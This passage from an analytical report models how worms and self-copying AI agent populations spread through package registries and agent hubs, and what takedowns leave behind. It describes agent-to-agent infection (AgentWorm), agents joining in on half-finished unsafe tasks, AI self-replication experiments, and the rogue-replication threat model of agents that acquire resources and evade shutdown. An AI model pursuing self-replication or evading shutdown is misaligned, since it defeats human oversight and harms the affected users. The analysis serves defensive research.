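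With agents, new introductions might not need an attacker. Wu and colleagues consider agents that spontaneously start to misbehave while doing legitimate work. If each of M independent decisions has a chance p of starting this, the chance of at least one case is 1 − (1 − p)^M. With p at one in 100,000, that chance is 63% after 100,000 decisions and almost 100% after a million. Agents that share a prompt or a model may fail together, so real cases would probably be more clustered than the formula assumes.

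The Tencent team tested whether agents that rarely misbehave by themselves would still join in. They built 20 scenarios in which an agent could take a prohibited action, and ran each once per model and condition. On normal tasks, the four main model set-ups took the action in 0–5% of runs. When the agent was given a half-finished unsafe task and told to continue, the rate rose to 40–95%. Every set-up took the action more often in this condition than when asked for it directly.

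This supports the idea that starting unsafe behavior and joining in are different tendencies. But the unsafe histories came from a model modified to refuse less, and 20 runs are too few to detect a one-in-100,000 event. No agent passed anything on to another, so the test measured adoption and not R.

### When cleaned systems can catch the worm again

An outbreak also slows as it runs out of clean systems. Its later course depends on whether cleaned systems can be reinfected. Ghosh and Kumar (2026), in *Internet malware propagation*, credit Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White with the first model of malware that allows reinfection, in 1991. Epidemiologists call it the SIS model, for susceptible, infected and susceptible again.

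Suppose a share i of all systems is infected. Each infected system would cause R new infections if all the others were clean, but only a share 1 − i of its attempts reach a clean system. The number of infections stops changing when R × (1 − i) = 1, which gives i = 1 − 1/R. At that level, two-thirds of systems are infected if R is 3 and one-sixth if R is 1.2, though not always the same ones.

Under this formula, an effective defence can look useless when R is high. Halving R from 20 to 10 only lowers the infected share from 95% to 90%. Halving it again to 5 lowers the share to 80%, but halving it from 2 to 1 lowers the share from 50% to zero.

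On a hub, the model would suit a developer who removes the malware and then installs another infected version a week later, but not a package that npm has protected by cancelling the stolen credential and blocking known copies of the worm. Ghosh and Kumar's larger model allows for both. It adds systems that are infected but not yet infectious, systems that have recovered but may lose their protection, and systems that were protected in advance.

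The square of their threshold formula is the infection rate in a clean network, multiplied by the average infectious period and by the share of newly infected systems that ever become infectious. Cleaning a system before it becomes infectious therefore also helps. In their simulations, the number of infections that a response prevented fell exponentially with the delay before it began. Many of their parameter values were assumed or taken from earlier papers, so this exponential pattern is more useful than the specific numbers.

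### AgentWorm's projection for 40,000 agents

Zhang and colleagues used the reinfection model to project how AgentWorm, the self-copying instructions they tested in the laboratory, might spread through 40,000 OpenClaw agents, about the number reported active in April 2026. They assumed that each agent contacts five others per interaction cycle and that people clean 5% of infected agents per cycle. Only the chance of infecting a contact came from their experiments, and it ranged from 40% to 84% depending on the language model.

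If an infected agent makes five contacts per cycle, it causes an average of 2.0 new infections per cycle when each contact has a 40% chance of infection, and 4.2 when the chance is 84%. The paper's graphs label these figures R0, the usual symbol for a reproduction number, but they count infections over one cycle, not over the whole time an agent stays infected. An agent with a 5% chance of being cleaned up each cycle stays infected for about 20 cycles on average.

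Zhang and colleagues converted both figures to continuous rates to get a threshold ratio. If each agent infects two others per cycle, the population triples, which corresponds to a continuous growth rate of ln 3, or 1.10. A 5% loss per cycle corresponds to a rate of −ln 0.95, or 0.051. The ratio of growth to loss is about 21. For the most easily infected model, the growth rate is ln 5.2, or 1.65, and the ratio is about 32.

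With these ratios, 1 − 1/R gives an infected share of 95% to 97%. If people instead cleaned half the infected agents every cycle, the share would still settle at 37% to 58%. The paper concludes that frequent cleanup alone could not prevent a compromise on this scale.

This conclusion is too strong, even under the projection's own assumptions. Cleaning more than 67% of infected agents per cycle would end the outbreak for the most resistant model, and cleaning 81% would end it for all of them. Whether that is feasible depends on how long a cycle lasts, which the projection doesn't specify. It would be very hard if a cycle took an hour, but it might not be if a cycle took a month.

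The conversion to continuous rates can also change whether an outbreak near the threshold grows or dies out. A direct count would give two infections per cycle for 20 cycles, or 40 in all, instead of 21, but both are far above one, so the outbreak grows either way. Zhang and colleagues find that an outbreak with one contact per cycle, a 63% success rate and 50% cleanup dies out, because their method in effect exposes new infections to cleanup in the same cycle (1.63 × 0.5 = 0.815). If cleanup could only remove infections from earlier cycles, the number would grow by 13% per cycle (0.5 + 0.63 = 1.13).

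The success rates are probably a smaller problem. They come from trials with up to three attempts, and each of the five contacts per cycle might allow fewer. With the first-attempt rates of 22% to 62%, the ratio would still be between about 14 and 28.

A bigger problem is uniform mixing, the assumption that any agent is equally likely to meet any other. An agent that serves one household might never talk to a stranger's agent, while one in a busy public channel might meet hundreds. Contacts also repeat, so in a group of six agents that only talk to one another, an infected agent can infect at most five others, however many cycles it lasts.

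The projection also treats each cleanup as a separate event. If infected agents spread the worm by recommending one skill, removing that skill from ClawHub would stop all of them at once from spreading it that way. A worm with these properties could grow very quickly among agents in constant contact, as Zhang and colleagues argue, but the 95% figure depends mostly on two numbers that nobody has measured.

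### Growth without cooperation

AgentWorm spreads between agents that are already running. Crawley and Tanaka model a population that tries to set up or recruit new units. They first assume that each unit works alone.

In each period, every unit makes one attempt, which succeeds with probability q. A success adds κ new units on average. The population also loses a fraction μ of its members each period. A population of N units therefore gains κqN and loses μN, for a net change of N × (κq − μ). The population grows if κq is greater than μ, or equivalently if q is greater than μ/κ.

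For example, if each success adds two units and the population loses 20% of its units per period, it grows only if the success rate is above 10%. At 15%, a hundred units gain 30 and lose 20 per period. This is equivalent to the earlier rule, because a unit lasts 1/μ periods on average and R is therefore κq/μ, which is 1.5 at that success rate.

The population size, N, cancels out of the condition for growth, so the threshold is the same for ten units as for ten thousand. A larger population only grows or shrinks by more units at a time. If this model were right, a laboratory could test a few agents and apply the result to a population of any size.

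### Growth with cooperation

In Crawley and Tanaka's second model, all N units work together on one attempt per period. The chance of success, p(N), rises with N, and a success adds κN units. The change per period is N × (κp(N) − μ), so the population grows only if p(N) is above μ/κ, which they call p_crit.

They find p(N) by treating the attempt as a search through a tree of possible actions, in three steps:

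1. Searching deeper solves some of the cases that have failed so far. Each small increase in depth solves the same fraction of those that remain, so the chance of failure falls exponentially with depth.
2. Each extra level multiplies the number of paths to explore. The cost therefore rises exponentially with depth, and the depth a group can reach rises only with the logarithm of its work.
3. The units share their discoveries and avoid repeating one another's work, so useful work is proportional to N.

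Together these give 1 − p(N) = (1 − p_ref) × (N/N_ref)^(−β), where N_ref is the size of a tested group, p_ref is its success rate, and β measures the gain from collaboration. Doubling the group multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−β).

The critical population size is the N at which p(N) equals p_crit. Substituting p_crit and rearranging gives:

N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit)]^(1/β)

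The population shrinks below a critical size and grows above it, even though no individual agent has become more capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found in the 1930s that goldfish survived longer in groups than alone.

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a laboratory tests 16 agents, which succeed 10% of the time, but growth requires a 20% success rate. They set β to 0.035, so doubling the group reduces the failure rate by only about 2.4%. Reducing the failure rate from 90% to 80% therefore requires a group (0.90/0.80)^(1/0.035) ≈ 28.9 times as large, or about 463 agents. The laboratory would see its 16 agents decline and might wrongly conclude that a group of any size would decline.

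The two authors therefore recommend increasing the number of agents gradually in controlled tests, and re-estimating the threshold for each new generation of models. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, but it has published results on hacking-related tasks only for groups of up to 16 agents.

### How far to trust the threshold

Because β is small, the formula raises a ratio to a very high power, so modest changes in the inputs greatly change the threshold. If p_crit rises from 0.20 to 0.30, the ratio becomes 0.90/0.70 and the threshold rises to about 21,000 agents. With κ equal to one, p_crit could rise this much if defenders removed 30% of units per period instead of 20%.

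The table changes one thing at a time. The last three rows are Crawley and Tanaka's own variants, and the rows above them apply their formula to other values.

| Change from the example | Critical population size |
|---|---|
| None | 463 |
| p_crit falls to 0.15 | 82 |
| p_crit rises to 0.30 | about 21,000 |
| The 16 tested agents succeed 15% of the time | 90 |
| β falls to 0.025 | about 1,800 |
| β rises to 0.069 | 88 |
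| Useful work grows more slowly than the group | 1,714 |
| Useful work levels off in large groups | 550 |
| Coordination costs eventually reduce useful work | 761, but groups above 2,610 shrink |

The two values of β in the table are the lowest and highest that Crawley and Tanaka estimated from OpenAI's results on SEC-Bench Pro, a test of writing working attacks for known software flaws. Both come from the same model at different reasoning settings, yet the threshold is 88 with one and about 1,800 with the other. Each estimate uses only three group sizes (1, 4 and 16 agents), and the test doesn't involve setting up new agents. Crawley and Tanaka present these results only as a consistency check.

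In the variant where useful work levels off, there may be no threshold, because no population of any size would grow if β were below about 0.026.

Another assumption is that the fraction lost stays the same at any size. Defenders may notice a larger group more easily, and growth could stop if they then remove a larger fraction of it. In the example, a population that had passed 463 would stop growing before it reached 21,000 if the loss rate had risen from 20% to 30% by then.

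The most doubtful assumption for a hub is that a success adds units in proportion to the size of the group. This makes sense if the agents find a weakness that each can use separately. But a stolen npm credential gives access to the same packages however many agents helped steal it. If each joint success added at most 50 units and the population lost 20% per period, it could never stay above 250, because above that size losses would exceed any possible gain. Cooperation could still make the population larger, but not without limit.

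The equation also describes an average, which can mislead when the whole group depends on one attempt. If κ is one and the loss rate is 20%, a success turns 1,000 units into 1,800 and a failure turns them into 800. At the threshold, one attempt in five succeeds and the average stays at 1,000. But a run with exactly one success in five periods ends with about 737. Rare lucky runs keep the average at 1,000 while most populations shrink. With these values, a typical population would need a success rate of about 27.5% to grow. In the formula, that rate corresponds to around 7,800 agents rather than 463.

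None of this undermines the qualitative result. If cooperation raises the success rate and a success benefits every member, tests on a small group can miss a danger that appears in a large one. But the figure of 463 is not an estimate for any real system.

### Why averages mislead on a hub

Most of these models use averages, which work best when members of the population are fairly similar. The worms of the early 2000s met that condition better than hub worms do. Code Red, for example, spread in 2001 by scanning the internet for vulnerable machines, so it didn't depend on who used whose software.

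Even for such worms, simple equations fit poorly. In *E-UDE*, Kumar, Ghosh and Kumar (2026) combined an epidemic model with a neural network and reduced the error on Code Red data by about two-thirds compared with a classical equation. Their model also takes the observed scanning activity as an input, so the good fit is weaker evidence that it could forecast a new outbreak.

In *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani examined records of 814 computer viruses from 1996 to 2000. Most never caused a significant outbreak. The ones that lasted had typical lifetimes of 6 to 14 months, depending on the type, yet infected only a tiny fraction of computers.

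The reinfection model has trouble explaining this. For a virus to persist on 0.1% of computers, 1 − 1/R must be 0.001, so R must be about 1.001. If R were slightly lower, the virus would die out, and if it were slightly higher, the virus would infect far more computers. So many different viruses are unlikely to have all had R values in such a narrow range.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani attribute this to some computers having vastly more connections than others. Suppose ten accounts out of a thousand are each linked to 200 others, and the rest are each linked to three. The average is about five links. If an infection has a 2% chance of crossing each link, an R calculated from the average would be 5 × 0.02, or 0.1.

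But infections travel along links, and the ten well-connected accounts have 40% of all link ends, so an infection has a 40% chance of arriving at one of them. From there it could spread along 200 more links. The average number of onward links is about 82, which makes R about 1.6. The outbreak can grow even though it was far below the threshold when calculated from the simple average.

In the scale-free network model, the most connected computers have so many links that the threshold for persistence falls to zero as the network grows. A virus with any infection rate above zero can then persist, but a weakly infectious one stays very rare. With an average of six links per computer, the infected share is about 2 × e^(−1/(3λ)), where λ is the infection rate per link divided by the cure rate. This gives about 7% when λ is 0.1 and about 0.25% when it is 0.05. In a uniform network where every computer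 has six links, both infections would die out, because λ would need to be above 1/6.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani find in *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks* that an uneven network still has the usual threshold if nodes with very many links are sufficiently rare. Every real hub also has a finite number of accounts, so its threshold can be very low but not zero.

### What measurements of npm and PyPI add

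Both registries are very uneven. According to *Small World with High Risks* (2019), 391 npm maintainers could each affect more than 10,000 packages in 2018, up from 59 in 2015. A carefully chosen group of 20 maintainers could reach more than half of all packages. *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (2021) found that only about a quarter of maintainers had any packages that depended on theirs. The top 1% owned an average of 180 packages each, with about 4,010 direct dependents.

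*Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner, 2026) found similar concentration on PyPI. It modelled how better or worse maintenance of one package would affect everything that depends on it, directly or indirectly. Of 718,750 packages, 730 (0.1%) accounted for about 80% of the total effect. Of these 730, 42.6% had a single maintainer, so stealing one person's login might be enough to control such a package.

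Ordinary security flaws show this concentration in practice. *Original Sin of npm* (Robinson, Ikram and colleagues, 2026) examined more than a million npm packages, 61% of which depended on at least one other. Seven flaws accounted for a quarter of all the cases it found, and 23 accounted for half.

Dependency counts overstate how far a worm would spread, because not every dependent installs the infected version while it is live, and one that does may have no publishing credential to steal.

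Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's result is also difficult to apply to a registry because links in their network run both ways, so a well-connected computer is both easy to infect and good at infecting others. On npm these two properties are separate, because a maintainer's exposure depends on what they install and their reach depends on who installs their packages.

In the thousand-account example, suppose the ten accounts that can reach 200 others are no more likely than anyone else to catch the worm. A new infection then hits one of them 1% of the time instead of 40%, and R falls back to 0.1. The uneven reach would still make outbreaks unpredictable, with many failing and an occasional one growing very large, but it would not lower the threshold. If influential maintainers also install far more software than others, the threshold would fall. We can't tell from dependency records whether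 they do, because the records list what each package requires, not everything its maintainer installs.

Popular packages may also lose infected versions sooner because more people watch them. The infected version of keyv, for example, was current for only about 100 minutes. If a popular package infects others a hundred times as fast as an obscure one but loses its infected version a hundred times as fast, the two have the same R. Multiplying the average infection rate by the average time to removal would overestimate R in this case.

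Matsuoka's warning about counting each group separately also applies to registries. Suppose each infection on npm causes 0.6 more on npm and 0.5 on PyPI, and each infection on PyPI causes 0.6 more on PyPI and 0.5 on npm. Each infection then causes 1.1 more in total, so the outbreak grows, even though 0.6 within each registry would be too few to sustain it. Wu and colleagues' equations account for this with a separate rate for each pair of groups, but those rates would have to come from real data.

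### What nobody has measured in the wild

Public data on hub worms include counts of infected packages and many removal times, but few reliable records of which infection caused which. The data on agents have much larger gaps.

| Quantity | Closest evidence so far |
|---|---|
| R for a worm on npm or PyPI | Counts and timelines, with few complete chains of infection |
| How often cleaned systems catch a worm again | An assumption in the models |
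| Contacts between different people's agents | An assumed five per cycle in AgentWorm's projection |
| Chance that an agent adopts what it receives | Laboratory tests |
| Units added per success, κ | None on a hub |
| Fraction of units lost per period, μ | None on a hub |
| Gain from cooperation, β | Related tests with up to 16 agents |

Laboratory values can't simply fill these gaps, because a measured R depends on the worm's surroundings as well as the worm itself. The R in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, for instance, depended partly on how often the researchers had the assistants share documents. The same worm could have an R of 2 in one company and 0.5 in another.

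The values for npm worms should be the easiest to obtain. npm has records of which credential published each infected version and when it removed that version. If victims also reported which installation had exposed the credential, investigators could reconstruct the chain and count the infections at each step. For agents, κ and μ may be impossible to measure in the wild until a population exists. Both are also constants in the models, but they would change as the population grew if suitable computers or stolen keys ran short.

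## What does a takedown remove, and what survives it?

The loss rate depends partly on takedowns, in which a hub removes a malicious artifact or closes the account behind it. A takedown stops new downloads from that hub, but it doesn't delete the copies that people have installed or that other servers hold. Any credentials the malware stole also still work.

### What a hub can take down

A hub can remove a single version, a whole package or repository, or an account. When npm removes a malicious package, it leaves an empty placeholder version, which keeps the name occupied. (These placeholders can confuse later research. The team behind *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) had 9,289 supposedly malicious npm versions after removing duplicates, and had to discard 1,502 of them as placeholders.)

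PyPI's administrators used to rely mainly on deleting the whole project, often with a ban on reusing its name. Deletion is practically irreversible, and PyPI had only one full-time security employee to check reports. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) describes a quicker step, in use since August 2024. Once an administrator quarantines a project, installers can no longer find it and its owner can't change it, but an administrator can still restore it. By the end of December, administrators had quarantined about 140 projects and cleared only one.

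Quarantine covers the whole project. If an attacker adds one bad release to an established package, users temporarily lose the good releases too.

AI models can suggest a package's name even after a hub has removed the package. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) examined the package names that recent models suggest. Thirteen of the npm names were placeholders for malware that npm had removed, and ten of the PyPI names had belonged to malware from before 2026. Blocking the name is therefore a useful part of a takedown, because a coding agent that follows such a suggestion finds nothing harmful as long as the block is in place.

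### Why the Go proxy keeps deleted code

Go, a programming language from Google, has no central site where authors upload packages, which Go calls modules. Each module is kept in its author's repository, usually on GitHub. By default, developers download modules through a proxy that Google runs, which stores a copy of each version the first time someone requests it.

The proxy keeps these copies so that other people's software still builds, and builds the same way, if an author deletes a repository or alters an old version. The copies never change, so everyone gets the same code each time, and their tools can check this against a public database of fingerprints. But the proxy also keeps its copy when GitHub removes a repository for containing malware.

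In *Beyond Takedown*, Bae and Yagemann (2026) measured how much malware survives this way. They studied a seeded campaign from 2025 whose operators copied legitimate Go modules, added hidden code that downloads further malware, and republished them under new accounts. The account names and files are so uniform that a single automated system probably produced them.

The researchers first searched GitHub by hand from March to June 2025. Fake accounts had starred the malicious repositories to make them look popular, so the researchers found more malware by checking what else those accounts had starred. They found 2,113 working malicious repositories in this search.

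They then collected 12.3 million entries from July 2024 to July 2025 from the proxy's public index, which lists the versions available through it. Removing repeats left about 573,000. They kept the 60,232 that shared a name with another owner's module and had first appeared since March 2025. A scanner built to detect this campaign flagged 2,297 of these. Eight were legitimate installers, which left 2,289 malicious versions. The GitHub search had found only 390 of them.

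By August, 1,586 of the 2,289 were no longer visible on GitHub because GitHub or the attackers had removed the repositories. The researchers had downloaded at least 1,577 of these (99.4%) from the proxy, and had fetched the other nine from GitHub after the proxy download failed.

The 99.4% is weaker evidence than it sounds because the researchers downloaded the code in July but checked GitHub in August, so some repositories may still have existed at the time of the download. In a smaller test, the GitHub check came first. Of the 390 versions that appeared in both searches, 74 were already gone from GitHub in June, and the proxy still served all 74 in July.

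The proxy's operators can act on malware once they know about it. After Bae and Yagemann reported their findings, GitHub removed 684 repositories that were still online, and Google's Go team remediated 1,377 module versions. If those versions all came from the list of 2,289, about 900 are unaccounted for in the paper.

The study covers one campaign, so the percentage may not hold for other Go malware. The researchers did not systematically recheck the proxy after August, and the public index does not cover companies' private proxies.

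They also did not measure how many people used the malicious modules, which is a larger gap. A copy on the proxy harms only someone who requests it, and few new users would find a module whose GitHub page is gone. But a project that already depends on the module could download it again whenever someone builds the project on a new machine.

### Mirrors that miss deletions

Packages removed from PyPI have long been able to survive on its mirrors too, though this is less deliberate. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023) explain in *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* that mirrors copy new packages at intervals, and that some mirroring software may not copy deletions. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *PackageIntel* that mirrors also got no formal notice when PyPI removed malware.

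The 2023 team searched 14 mirrors for 2,035 known malicious packages and found 1,661 of them (82%) on Tsinghua University's mirror. This share is probably too high as a general estimate because, when PyPI had already deleted a package, the team looked for a sample on mirrors, including Tsinghua's. Packages that had vanished everywhere were therefore less likely to enter the collection.

In 2024, the PackageIntel team found over 1,000 malicious packages on five mirrors, 781 of them on Tsinghua's. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026), whose field work seems to date from the same year, reports over 4,500. That total apparently counts a package once for every mirror that held it, since the paper's counts for six mirrors add up to 4,520. The number of different packages could be as low as 1,225, the count for Tencent's mirror.

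Four of those six mirrors held over 1,000 malicious packages each. Huawei's held two and Aliyun's held one, so a mirror can evidently avoid holding most malicious packages. Tsinghua and Tencent removed their copies after the researchers told them.

PyPI has since made deletions easier to follow. According to its announcement, it now publishes each project's status, including quarantine, in a form that installers and mirrors can read automatically. A mirror still has to check the status and act on it.

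### How long malicious artifacts stay up

Older measurements suggest that malware could stay on a registry for more than a year. In *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages*, Duan, Alrawi and colleagues (2020) studied 651 malicious packages on npm, PyPI and RubyGems, the Ruby registry. They had found 339 of these themselves, and others had reported the rest.

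More recent times are much shorter. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 attacks on npm and PyPI that used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. PyPI has response times for the more than 2,000 malware reports it handled in 2025, and its April 2026 incident report gives exact times for two hijacked packages, litellm and telnyx. The security company Corgea (2026) collected registry records that give the times for four npm packages infected in September 2026.

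| Malicious artifacts | Time until removal or quarantine | Measured from |
|---|---|---|
| 651 packages found by 2019 | Over 400 days for 20% | Upload |
| 41 hijacked releases, 2018–2026 | Median 3.1 hours; longest known 2.5 days | Upload |
| Malware reports to PyPI, 2025 | 66% within 4 hours, 92% within 24 hours; longest 4 days | Report |
| litellm, 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | Upload |
| telnyx, 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes | Upload |
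| Four npm packages, September 2026 | 4 hours 25 minutes | Upload |

Most of the recent removal times are for hijacked releases of packages that people already used, whereas the older collection included many imitations with misspelled names. Duan and colleagues found that popular malicious packages tended to disappear sooner, possibly because more people could notice them. The difference in times therefore doesn't show that registries now remove malware thousands of times faster.

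Obscure malware can still last for years. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a package that stole Amazon cloud credentials, stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, and was downloaded 37,100 times. All these figures leave out malware that nobody has found yet, so true lifetimes must be longer on average.

PyPI's 2025 figures are also limited because they measure time only from when a report arrives. The first report on litellm came 79 minutes after the upload, and quarantine followed a little over an hour later. For telnyx, the first report came after 105 minutes. About half the exposure in each case therefore occurred before PyPI heard of the problem, and better handling of reports could not have prevented it.

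PyPI automatically quarantined telnyx after trusted reporters flagged it, but it took longer after the first report than it had with litellm. This may be because the system waits for more than one credible report, as PyPI proposed in 2024. Waiting protects legitimate projects from false accusations but leaves malware up for longer.

Removal within a few hours may be too slow for a popular package or a fast worm. The malicious litellm versions had over 119,000 downloads before the quarantine, though some would have been repeated automatic installations. ChainDrop infected more than 400 packages in less than four hours. Since R depends on the infection rate as well as the time online, removal after three hours might end one outbreak but barely slow another.

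The fake OpenAI repository on Hugging Face collected its downloads in under 18 hours, so removing it the next day would not have prevented them, though the count was probably inflated. ClawHub was slower in at least one case, where Antiy found 60 skills still online four days after Koi had exposed the campaign.

### The payload that returned after 111 days

The four npm packages of September 2026 contained an old version of Shai-Hulud. Woollacott reports that Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido found its main file to be identical to the one from the 19 May wave, 111 days earlier. npm's new automatic scanning did not stop it.

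Woollacott writes that the four uploads took place within an hour. According to the more precise registry times that Corgea collected, they took place within about a second of each other, so a program probably published all four. npm had replaced them with placeholders by 13:50 UTC that day.

The 111-day gap applies only to this file. ChainDrop, another worm in the Shai-Hulud family, had spread in August. The length of the gap therefore depends on whether one tracks a file, a family of worms or a group of attackers.

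The file could have come back through a machine that was infected in May, stayed infected, and later gained access to a valid publishing credential. Someone could also have kept the old file and released it again, perhaps with a credential stolen months before. That person would not have needed any link to the original operators, because infected packages had been public and copies of the worm's source code had appeared on GitHub in May, as Akamai (2026) reports.

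We can't tell from the published details which of these happened. If an infected machine did survive from May, that would be evidence that one infection can last for months, but it would not show that the worm kept spreading during that time.

### Files, access and active populations

Whether spread continues after a takedown depends on what survives. A file on the Go proxy does nothing until someone runs it. A stolen credential also does nothing by itself, but it lets an attacker start again without breaking in. An active population keeps reproducing, so no one has to restart it.

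The Go and PyPI studies give strong evidence that files persist, and there is also good evidence that attackers' access does. The first Shai-Hulud worm posted stolen credentials in public GitHub repositories, according to Krebs on Security (2025), so removing infected packages from npm left the credentials with anyone who had already found them. PyPI's ordinary publishing tokens are long-lived, and PyPI warns in its incident report that a thief can use one much later, even if nobody has noticed the theft. The litellm and telnyx attacks happened after a token was exposed through Trivy, a security tool that had been compromised.

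Malware can also keep its access to a machine after the hub removes the original package. In the May 2026 wave, it planted backdoors in the settings of Claude Code and the code editor VS Code, Shah reports in *Mini Shai-Hulud strikes again*. The security company Expel reports in *Stories from the SOC* that it kept seeing incidents involving compromised npm packages for weeks after the November 2025 wave.

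An older case suggests that installed malware can keep running for months after a takedown. Duan and colleagues obtained a large internet provider's records of the web addresses that computers had looked up. Lookups linked to one malicious package continued until the records ended in September 2019, although the package had been removed in December 2018. The researchers couldn't confirm that every lookup came from an infected machine. They found no public warning about the package, so its victims may not have known they had anything to remove.

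None of these cases shows an active population lasting for months on a hub. Shai-Hulud 2.0 lingered for a month, mostly through one infected editor add-on. OpenAI's agents left files that other agents later found and used, but OpenAI had started both groups. A takedown has little effect on an agent that is already running unless the agent depends on the removed artifact or account.

### Why clean-up must cover several hubs

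A responder who fixes only one part of an infection may have to start again. If npm removes the infected versions but the maintainer's stolen token still works, the attacker can publish more infected versions. If the maintainer replaces the token on a machine that is still infected, the malware can steal the new token.

Corgea recommends isolating the machine first, then removing the package from the project's files, clearing stored copies and rebuilding on a clean machine. The owner should then replace every credential the malware could have reached and check for unauthorised releases. npm can't do most of this for its users. It can cancel its own tokens, but only the owner or the issuing service can cancel a PyPI token, a GitHub login or a cloud key.

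The May 2026 campaign spanned several accounts and platforms. The software security company JFrog counted 325 hijacked npm packages in the wave of 19 May and found that six came from a second maintainer's account, so closing the main account would not have been enough. It also traced the campaign to a legitimate PyPI package. npm cancelled tokens on 19 May, but this did not prevent the Red Hat incident two weeks later, in which the attacker used a GitHub account.

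Acting quickly can also cause damage if responders take steps in the wrong order. TrustedSec's *Shai-Hulud Is Back, and This Time It Ate the Whole Ecosystem* reports that the May malware included a switch that could delete files on the victim's machine. TrustedSec expects this to make some organisations hesitate before isolating an infected machine. JFrog describes an earlier wave with a destructive component that monitored a token. If cancelling a token can trigger such a component, the victim needs a safe backup before the hub acts. But waiting for every victim to make one would give the attacker more time to publish.

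Public notice can also give attackers a deadline to act before. npm had announced that it would cancel an older type of publishing token on 9 December 2025, and Shai-Hulud 2.0 struck about two weeks before that date. Aikido thinks the attacker wanted one more wave before the deadline. The timing fits that motive but doesn't prove it. Warning known victims privately would avoid this problem, but it would miss victims whom nobody has identified.

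For the copies that remain, Bae and Yagemann propose a public, machine-readable list of every module version that a proxy's operators have acted on, with the date. They also suggest marking versions whose original repository has disappeared. Responders could then check those stored copies first, although a missing repository doesn't prove malware, because developers also delete harmless projects.

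## What would limit a population's size, and would rivals compete?

Even if no hub removed it, a population would stop growing once it ran out of something it needs. The worms, incidents and experiments so far suggest that it needs publishing credentials, computers that can run a model, victims it can reach, and money.

### What could run short

A stolen publishing credential gives a worm access to a fixed set of packages. Once one copy has infected them, a second copy that steals the same credential gains nothing. npm can also cancel tokens in bulk, as it did on 19 May 2026. But people keep leaving usable credentials in place. Unit 42 reports that credentials at the security tool Trivy were only partly replaced after a minor breach in late February 2026, and that a criminal group called TeamPCP exploited this in March. The group then put malicious code behind 76 of the 77 version labels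 of one Trivy component.

An agent that runs its own model also needs a powerful computer. In the self-copying experiments by Air and colleagues, each copy of Qwen3.5-122B ran on two H100s, data-centre GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B needed one A100, an older data-centre GPU. Few hijacked machines would have either type of GPU.

This hardware limit is loosening as small models improve. The team tested two Qwen models of the same size on a single A100. The older one produced no working copies in 25 runs, and its successor produced four in 31. An agent with stolen keys to hosted models can avoid the limit, but only until the issuing companies cancel the keys.

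A population also runs out of new victims. The version of Shai-Hulud that became public in May checks that no other copy is running on the machine, according to Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud*, so infecting a machine twice doesn't add a second working copy. On a skill hub, the limit may be users' attention. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*, put the number of skills for OpenClaw at more than 60,000, and users have to notice a malicious skill among them before they install it.

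If the population rents its computers, its size depends partly on money. The thesis *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes a program that rents file-sharing servers with Bitcoin and starts copies of itself on them. To be sure of surviving, the fleet must earn enough each day to cover the rent on all its servers. In a simulation without income, the servers spent their starting money and expired on a predictable schedule.

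In a second run, the simulated fleet had an income, with some periods of little or no income. This tested whether the copying machinery kept working, but not whether real servers could earn enough to cover their rent, because the income was artificial and designed to produce a surplus. For AI agents, the rent would be much higher. If suitable hardware cost $50 a day per agent (an invented figure), a thousand agents would have to keep finding enough customers or fraud victims to bring in $50,000 a day.

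### How scarcity changes the growth equation

Crawley and Tanaka point out that κ, the number of new units that a success adds per existing member, stays constant only while computing power, credentials and recruitable AI systems are plentiful. When these are scarce, κ becomes a function of the population size N, written κ(N). They don't specify the function's form.

In a simple model, K machines can each host one unit, and agents find them at random. If N are already in use, a share N/K of the finds is useless, so κ(N) = κ₀ × (1 − N/K), where κ₀ is the value of κ when every machine is free.

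A population of agents that work alone stops growing at N = K × (1 − μ/(κ₀q)), where K is the number of suitable machines, κ₀ is the number of units added per success, q is the success rate and μ is the loss rate. If each success adds two units, the success rate is 15% and the loss rate is 20%, N is a third of K. With 3,000 suitable machines, the population would level off at 1,000, leaving most of the machines free. Raising the loss rate to 25% would halve the population to 500.

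When agents cooperate, a larger group succeeds more often but gains less from each success. The group grows only if (1 − N/K) × p(N) is greater than μ/κ₀, where p(N) is its success rate. The table applies this condition to Crawley and Tanaka's example, in which the population needed 463 agents to grow.

| Suitable machines (K) | Size needed to start growing | Size at which growth stops |
|---|---|---|
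| 10,000 | No size is enough | – |
| 15,000 | about 640 | about 3,050 |
| 20,000 | about 570 | about 4,800 |
| 50,000 | about 500 | about 15,900 |
| No limit | 463 | Never |

With 10,000 machines, the population shrinks at every size, because by the time the group is large enough to succeed often, too many machines are already in use. The product peaks at 0.199, just short of the 0.2 it must exceed, so a slightly more capable model would change the result. The numbers of machines are invented, but they show that scarcity can cap a population, raise the minimum size it needs to grow, or prevent growth altogether.

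### The rogue replication threat model

The idea of an AI population that funds its own growth predates the experiments. Google DeepMind and other researchers proposed a "self-proliferation" model in May 2023, according to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). In this model, an AI system earns money, acquires resources, copies and improves itself, and then uses the larger population to earn more.

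In 2024 METR introduced its rogue replication threat model. Air and colleagues summarise it as treating autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. At the time, it was uncertain whether agents could get enough computing power to keep growing, and whether people could find and stop them all.

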